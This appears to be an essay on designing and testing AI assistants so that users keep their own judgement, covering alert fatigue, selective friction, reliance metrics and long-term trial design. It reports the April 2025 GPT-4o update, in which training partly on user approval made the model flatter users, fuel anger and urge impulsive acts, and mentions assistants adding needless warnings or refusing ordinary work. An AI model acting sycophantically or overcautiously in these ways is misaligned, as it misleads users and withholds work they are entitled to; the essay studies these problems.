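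Hospitals have a longer record with alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. As with the permission prompts in Claude Code, a high override rate doesn't prove inattention, because many of these alerts aren't specific enough to be useful. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes of declining attention, which are having too much to process and seeing the same alert too many times. Changing an alert's appearance might help with the repetition, but it wouldn't reduce the workload.

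The timing of alerts also matters. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they open a patient's chart "with a very specific goal", so an alert about something else is not a priority at that moment.

### One user over thirty sessions

Selective friction is an alternative to a warning that is always on screen. It interrupts the user only when an answer is uncertain or a mistake would have serious consequences.

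Suppose the paralegal gets ten answers in each of 30 sessions, and 30 of the 300 are wrong. As before, a check takes one minute and catches 80% of mistakes, and a mistake that gets through takes twenty minutes to fix. With a fixed warning, she sees "AI can make mistakes" ten times in the first session. It appears with both right and wrong answers, so she can't use it to decide which ones to check. She learns from results as she would without the warning, and if the first fifteen answers look right, she stops checking halfway through the second session.

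Now suppose the assistant instead interrupts her only for the 30 answers it is least sure of, about one per session, and half of those are wrong. Because she catches 80% of mistakes, she finds one in 40% of these checks, which gives her a reason to keep responding. The chance that 15 of these answers in a row look right to her is only about one in 2,000. She may stop checking the other 270 answers, which is the right decision because only 15 of them are wrong, so a check takes 60 seconds and saves an average of 53.

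| What she does over 30 sessions | Time spent checking | Mistakes that get through | Time spent fixing | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a fixed warning | 0 min | 30 | 600 min | 600 min |
| Checks every answer | 300 min | 6 | 120 min | 420 min |
| Checks only when prompted | 30 min | 18 | 360 min | 390 min |

The selective prompt should stay effective longer because the user sees it 30 times instead of 300, usually with a night in between for her attention to recover, and because it keeps proving useful. But it lets through three times as many mistakes as checking everything, so it would be the wrong choice if mistakes were much more serious.

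The prompt's usefulness also depends on how well the assistant can identify answers that are likely to be wrong. If it chose the 30 answers at random, only about three would be wrong, and she would soon learn to dismiss the prompt. Even a good prompt can mislead her if she assumes that answers without one are correct, because the prompt won't appear when the assistant is confident but wrong.

A prompt to check high-stakes answers can start to look like a fixed warning, because the assistant may be right about nearly all of them and the user's checks seldom find anything. If a mistake would take 200 minutes to fix, she should keep checking until she thinks the assistant is more than 99% reliable. To do so, she has to keep the stakes in mind through a long run of checks that find nothing.

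### Has anyone tested selective friction?

Researchers have tested parts of the idea, but the experiments with AI advice described here don't show whether any effect lasts. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 100 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects and could click to see a language model's answer. For some people, an extra button appeared on subjects where they had outscored the model in a short quiz. It came with a reminder of both scores and a question about whether they really wanted to see the answer.

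The extra click reduced requests for the model's answers, with little change in accuracy. But people who had the extra click also made fewer requests about biology, where the extra button never appeared. They may have concluded that the model was worse in general, or become more confident in themselves. So an extra step in one place can change behaviour elsewhere, which would be harmful if it discouraged people from using the assistant on topics where it is more accurate than they are.

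That experiment took place in one session and selected subjects based on the user's ability, rather than selecting individual answers based on the model's uncertainty. The confidence figure in the meal experiment did depend on the AI's uncertainty, but people used it for only a few minutes. The traffic lights that helped physicians spot flawed advice from ChatGPT varied from case to case, but there were only six cases. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that hospitals in single-site studies have found it feasible to sort alerts into tiers by severity. The three-week security study lasted long enough to measure habituation, but it varied how a warning looked, not when it appeared.

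*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* points out that researchers have mostly studied which intervention to use separately from when to use it. They could test the two together by randomly assigning people to a fixed warning, a selective prompt or neither for 30 sessions, and planting comparable mistakes in the assistant's answers at the start and the end.

### Is friction worth the trouble?

Adding friction to every answer wastes time whenever the assistant is right. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and every answer comes with a 30-second wait. If the wait stopped people from following wrong advice as often as the forcing designs did in the meal experiment, it would prevent one such error for about every 125 answers, or roughly an hour of waiting. That may be worthwhile for a doctor prescribing a dangerous drug, but not for someone looking up recipes. Buçinca and colleagues therefore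 suggest reserving the strongest designs for the few cases where they are likely to improve a decision substantially. This would still waste some time, because the assistant has to predict which cases those are.

Friction can also be paternalistic, interfering with people's choices for their own good. The paralegal may have sensibly decided that a routine letter isn't worth checking, and a designer who has never seen the letter overrules her. One reply is that she keeps the final say. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) defends selective friction on these grounds, since a yellow flag marks an uncertain prediction without hiding it. Hussein Keke and colleagues let people skip the first attempt, and almost nobody skipped it. But a prompt still takes time even when people are free to ignore it, and the objection is stronger against a forced wait than against a flag.

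The objection is also weaker when someone else would suffer from the mistake. Requiring a check before the paralegal sends a client a deadline protects the client, so it isn't paternalism towards the paralegal. Making an adult practise a skill she no longer wants is harder to justify. A designer could instead ask her in advance which skills she wants to keep and add friction only for those.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, view friction much more favourably. They argue that effortless interfaces already exploit people's tendency to avoid mental work, and that assistants should show users structured disagreements between several AI agents instead of one polished conclusion. They are right that an interface without friction also shapes behaviour. But that doesn't mean users would be better off judging a debate every time they ask a question, and the authors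 accept that low-effort design is sensible for low-stakes searches.

Finally, users may leave for a rival that just gives them the answer. The most popular assistant in Ibrahim's comparison was the most agreeable one, and Buçinca and colleagues expect people to resist interfaces that are harder to use. The number who leave could be small. Participants rated their willingness to use the forcing designs frequently at 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.78 for the simpler designs, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But they gave those ratings after a few minutes of choosing ingredients, so the ratings may not reflect how people would feel after a month of delays at work. An employer can require the same checks whichever assistant its staff use, so a law firm has less reason to worry about rivals than a company selling a chatbot to the public.

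## How can developers train and test for users' long-term judgement?

Designers can put a prompt or a delay before an assistant's answer, but training determines what kind of answer it is. The paralegal might get a summary that she can paste into the file, or one with a note that two clauses seem to conflict and she should read both. If training favours the summary without the note, designers have to counteract that through the interface.

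### What an immediate rating leaves out

Suppose the paralegal rates each summary as soon as she gets it. She will probably rate the finished one higher because it saves her ten minutes, whereas with the annotated one she has to go back to the contract, where she may find that the conflict doesn't matter. Her rating can't reflect whether she will still be able to spot a faulty clause in ten weeks, because she doesn't know that yet.

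A developer who trains on such ratings can unintentionally make users dependent. The ratings reward complete, agreeable answers immediately and don't measure later effects. Training would favour the finished summary whether it ruined her judgement, left it unchanged, or improved it by giving her more time for difficult contracts.

Liu and colleagues contrast assistants, which keep giving solutions when asked, with a good mentor, who eventually stops and talks to the student about learning. They conclude that developers should train for people's long-term ability and that surface-level changes won't achieve this. Their experiments don't test that proposal because they didn't compare assistants trained in different ways.

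Developers could ask people to rate answers again after a few weeks, but people can only lower their ratings for consequences they have noticed. If the paralegal never hears that a summary left out a penalty clause, she will rate it as highly as before. A test of what she can do alone might reveal the problem, but developers couldn't tell from one score after 400 summaries which of them helped or harmed her.

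A more practical approach is to give groups of people assistants that answer in different ways, see which group's judgement holds up best, and train the model to answer as that group's assistant did. The choice of goal still matters, because a developer who rewarded only users' unaided skill might produce an assistant that refuses to summarise anything.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training on user approval contributed to a failed update. The company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

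OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals that measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.7 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply has the higher total, 0.78 to 0.66. If they make up 60%, the flattering reply does, 0.78 to 0.74.

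Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Both had good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on a test of approval, so the test also needed to measure something else.

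OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on rolling back the GPT‑4o update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help reduce flattery that people tire of. But someone who never learns of an assistant's mistakes can stay satisfied with it for years, so developers still need to measure users' judgement separately.

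OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the new ratings signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed. The episode is good evidence that training partly on approval can make a model worse, but the update was live for only a few days, so it doesn't show how such a model affects people's habits.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

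Anthropic trains Claude using a long statement of its intentions for the model, which it calls a constitution. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage people to use or rely on it more than is in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about them having other support too.

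The constitution also treats paternalism as a fault. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to add needless warnings, lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, or check in more often than a simple task requires.

Endorsement on reflection is a sensible standard, but it is hard to apply within a single conversation. The paralegal might be happy to stop reading routine leases but dismayed to find that she can no longer spot a problem in an unusual one. She and Claude may both have no sign that she is losing this skill. Her standards may also change with use. If after a year she endorses a degree of reliance she would have rejected at the start, it is unclear which judgement should count.

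OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Human agency is one of the five core values in the latest version, which OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves.

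*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that warn against two opposite errors. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency. The model should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, for instance before they send an angry email, but leave the decision to them.

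Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems to be an easy case too, because the possible harm is visible in the request. The paralegal's four-hundredth request for a routine summary is harder, because nothing in it suggests a problem and any harm comes from the whole series of requests. A reminder to read the contract would also be tiresome.

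Written standards don't guarantee good behaviour. When OpenAI released the April 2025 update, its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI had said its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions".

### Do the models meet these standards?

Neither company claims that its models fully comply. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI describes the Spec as behaviour it is working towards, and Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. No published test appears to show that either company's models preserve people's judgement over weeks of use.

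Some benchmarks measure part of what the companies want. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) created *HumanAgencyBench*, which uses language models to write users' requests and grade assistants' replies. It covers six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. The assistants they tested showed low to moderate support for users' agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, so an overall score can hide a serious weakness.

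A benchmark of this kind is practical to run before every launch, and it can show whether an assistant offers to teach, but not whether users learn. Li and colleagues argue more generally that finding no unacceptable replies in a sample isn't evidence that sustained use is safe. Simulated users can help researchers find bad patterns, such as an assistant expressing growing certainty about an unresolved question, but simulated dependence doesn't show that real people would become dependent.

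Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude was undermining people's judgement. Unlike a benchmark, the study covers real use, but a conversation log can't show how well the same person would have judged without Claude.

### Accuracy can rise while judgement gets worse

To find out whether people keep their judgement, researchers need to know what they thought before they saw the assistant's answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures that use this information:

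reliance on AI = times the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

self-reliance = times the person keeps their right answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Someone with perfect judgement would score 1 on both reliance and self-reliance. Someone who accepts everything the AI suggests scores 1 on reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse.

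Suppose the paralegal makes 100 decisions about contract clauses in her first session with an assistant and 100 comparable ones in her twentieth. For each decision, she writes down her own answer, sees the assistant's and then gives a final answer.

| Before she sees the AI's answer | Decisions | Finally right, session 1 | Finally right, session 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She and the AI are both right | 30 | 30 | 30 |
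| She is wrong and the AI is right | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| She is right and the AI is wrong | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| She and the AI are both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 74 |

From session 1 to session 20, the number of decisions she gets right rises by four, and her reliance on the AI rises from 0.60 to 0.90. But her self-reliance falls from 0.80 to 0.40. She gives up a right answer four times in session 1 and twelve times in session 20.

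She gains twelve right answers by accepting more good advice and loses eight by accepting more bad advice. This is an improvement if every mistake is equally harmful, but it does more harm than good if the eight new mistakes are on average more than one and a half times as harmful as the twelve she now avoids.

The effect of her habits also depends on the work. Suppose the firm moves her to contracts that she knows better than the assistant does, and she is right in 40 of the 60 disagreements. She would get 74 of the 100 decisions right with her habits from session 1, but only 64 with those from session 20. A developer who had measured accuracy only on the first kind of contract would have missed this drop.

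Self-reliance can miss a loss of skill, though, because it counts only cases where the person was right at first. The AI was wrong in 30 of the 100 decisions, and the paralegal was right at first in 20 of those. Suppose her own reading got worse, and she was right at first in only 5 of the 30. If she kept her answer in the four most obvious of those five, she would still score 0.80. Researchers therefore also need to test how well she does without the AI.

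### What would a sound trial look like?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant that points out doubtful clauses preserves people's judgement better than one that just gives finished answers. The developer recruits 900 paralegals and randomly assigns 300 to each assistant and 300 to work without AI. Each paralegal completes 20 sessions over ten weeks. In the first and last sessions, all three groups review fictional contracts with the same ordinary assistant, whose answers include a few planted errors. Everyone then takes a test without AI, and another a month later.

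Each part of the trial rules out a different explanation of the results:

| Part of the trial | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random assignment to an assistant | Careful people preferred one assistant and careless people the other. |
| A group without AI | People changed because of ten weeks' practice or because they had seen the test before. |
| The same assistant for everyone in the test sessions | One assistant's mistakes were easier to spot, but its users hadn't changed. |
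| Planted errors of matched difficulty | The mistakes in the last session were harder to spot than those in the first. |
| Repeated measurements | The groups already differed at the start. |
| A withdrawal test | People did well only because the assistant did the work. |
| A delayed follow-up | People did badly only because they were annoyed at losing the assistant or briefly out of practice. |

Researchers have to plant errors to test whether users catch them, because good assistants make too few mistakes of their own. If an assistant is right 97% of the time, it makes only about three errors in 100 decisions, and a paralegal using it may have known the right answer to just one or two of those. But planting twenty errors in a session would teach people that the assistant is unreliable.

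Developers can plant two errors per person in each session and combine the results, which gives 600 errors per session for a group of 300. If people are right at first in half of these cases, the trial can reliably detect a difference in self-reliance of about 0.1 between groups. Half the people in each group see one set of errors in the first session and the other in the last, and the rest see them in the opposite order, so that the two sessions are equally difficult overall.

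In the test sessions only, the developer should ask people for their own answers before they see the assistant's. Answering first can itself reduce over-reliance, so doing this in every session could protect people from the effect the trial is meant to measure.

Li and colleagues suggest studying not only how people behave but also whether they understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered real alternatives and felt able to decline it. Researchers should also decide in advance what would count as harm. Otherwise, the developer in this example could point to the four extra right answers and ignore the drop in self-reliance.

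### Dropout and forbidden use

A ten-week trial will lose participants, and it may lose different kinds of people from each group. Suppose each group has 150 careful people, who would score 80% on the final test, and 150 careless people, who would score 40%. Each group would average 60% if everyone stayed. But if the assistant that points out doubtful clauses irritates 90 careless people so much that they leave, the rest of its group will average about 69%. The assistant will seem to have improved people's judgement by nine points, although the average rose only because careless people left.

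Adjusting for differences at the start helps, but the best remedy is to keep more participants in the study. The developer can pay participants to take the final tests even if they stopped using the assistant weeks earlier, and then compare everyone by the group they were assigned to. It should also report how much the result could change if the people who missed the final tests had done very well or very badly.

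Some people assigned to the group without AI will use it anyway. If 35% of them used it as much as the other groups did, a true effect of ten points would appear to be only 6.5 points. Researchers should record unauthorised use and report how much it may have diluted the effect. Simply removing these people could bias the results, because those who break the rules may differ from those who follow them.

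Usage logs are more reliable than self-reports, although self-reports can be fairly accurate. Liu and colleagues compared the two and found that about 84% of the 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant had sent it no messages.

### Models that change during the trial

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. A ten-week trial could easily span an update, and the developer might have replaced the model entirely by the time the results were ready.

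The developer can keep the trial's model fixed while other users get the new one. If a security problem makes an update unavoidable, both assistants should get it on the same day. That keeps the comparison fair, though the result then applies to the versions before and after the update combined. Li and colleagues also want companies to report the exact configuration they tested, including the instructions and memory settings, because these can change an assistant's behaviour even if the underlying model stays the same.

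Trial results would stay useful for longer if developers tested a way of answering, such as pointing out doubtful clauses, on several models. Nobody yet knows whether a good benchmark score for encouraging learning predicts that users will learn, so developers could also run a quick benchmark on each assistant in the trial. If assistants with higher scores repeatedly left people with better judgement, developers would have some reason to trust the benchmark at the next launch.

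Li and colleagues acknowledge that long studies are expensive and may delay useful products. They suggest matching the amount of testing to the product's role, so that a tool for one narrow task needs less than a personal adviser people consult every day. A developer could also release a new version to some users while a trial continues, provided it can withdraw that version quickly if the results are bad.

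### Is it ethical to plant errors?

Planting an error deceives users and could harm someone who acts on it. Developers can tell participants beforehand that some answers may be wrong, without saying which, and ask for their consent. The warning may make participants more careful than usual, but the comparison between groups is still fair if every group hears it.

It is harder to decide when to hold the debriefing, in which researchers reveal the errors and explain why they planted them. People who learn the truth after the first session will trust the assistant less, which would change the result. But if researchers wait three months, people may believe something false in the meantime. Fictional contracts largely solve this problem, since a wrong notice period in an invented lease doesn't misinform anyone about a real one. However, people may check an invented contract less carefully than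 one that could cost a client money. Researchers would need to correct errors about health or someone's actual legal position immediately, even if that made the trial less informative.

Ten weeks without an assistant could also put paralegals in the group without AI at a disadvantage if their colleagues have one, so their employers should adjust their workload, and they should be free to leave the trial. Following people for months also means collecting a lot of data about them. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, keeping it for a limited time and obtaining consent. For this trial, researchers would need the answers people gave before and after seeing the assistant's advice and a record of when they used AI, but wouldn't need to read their private conversations.
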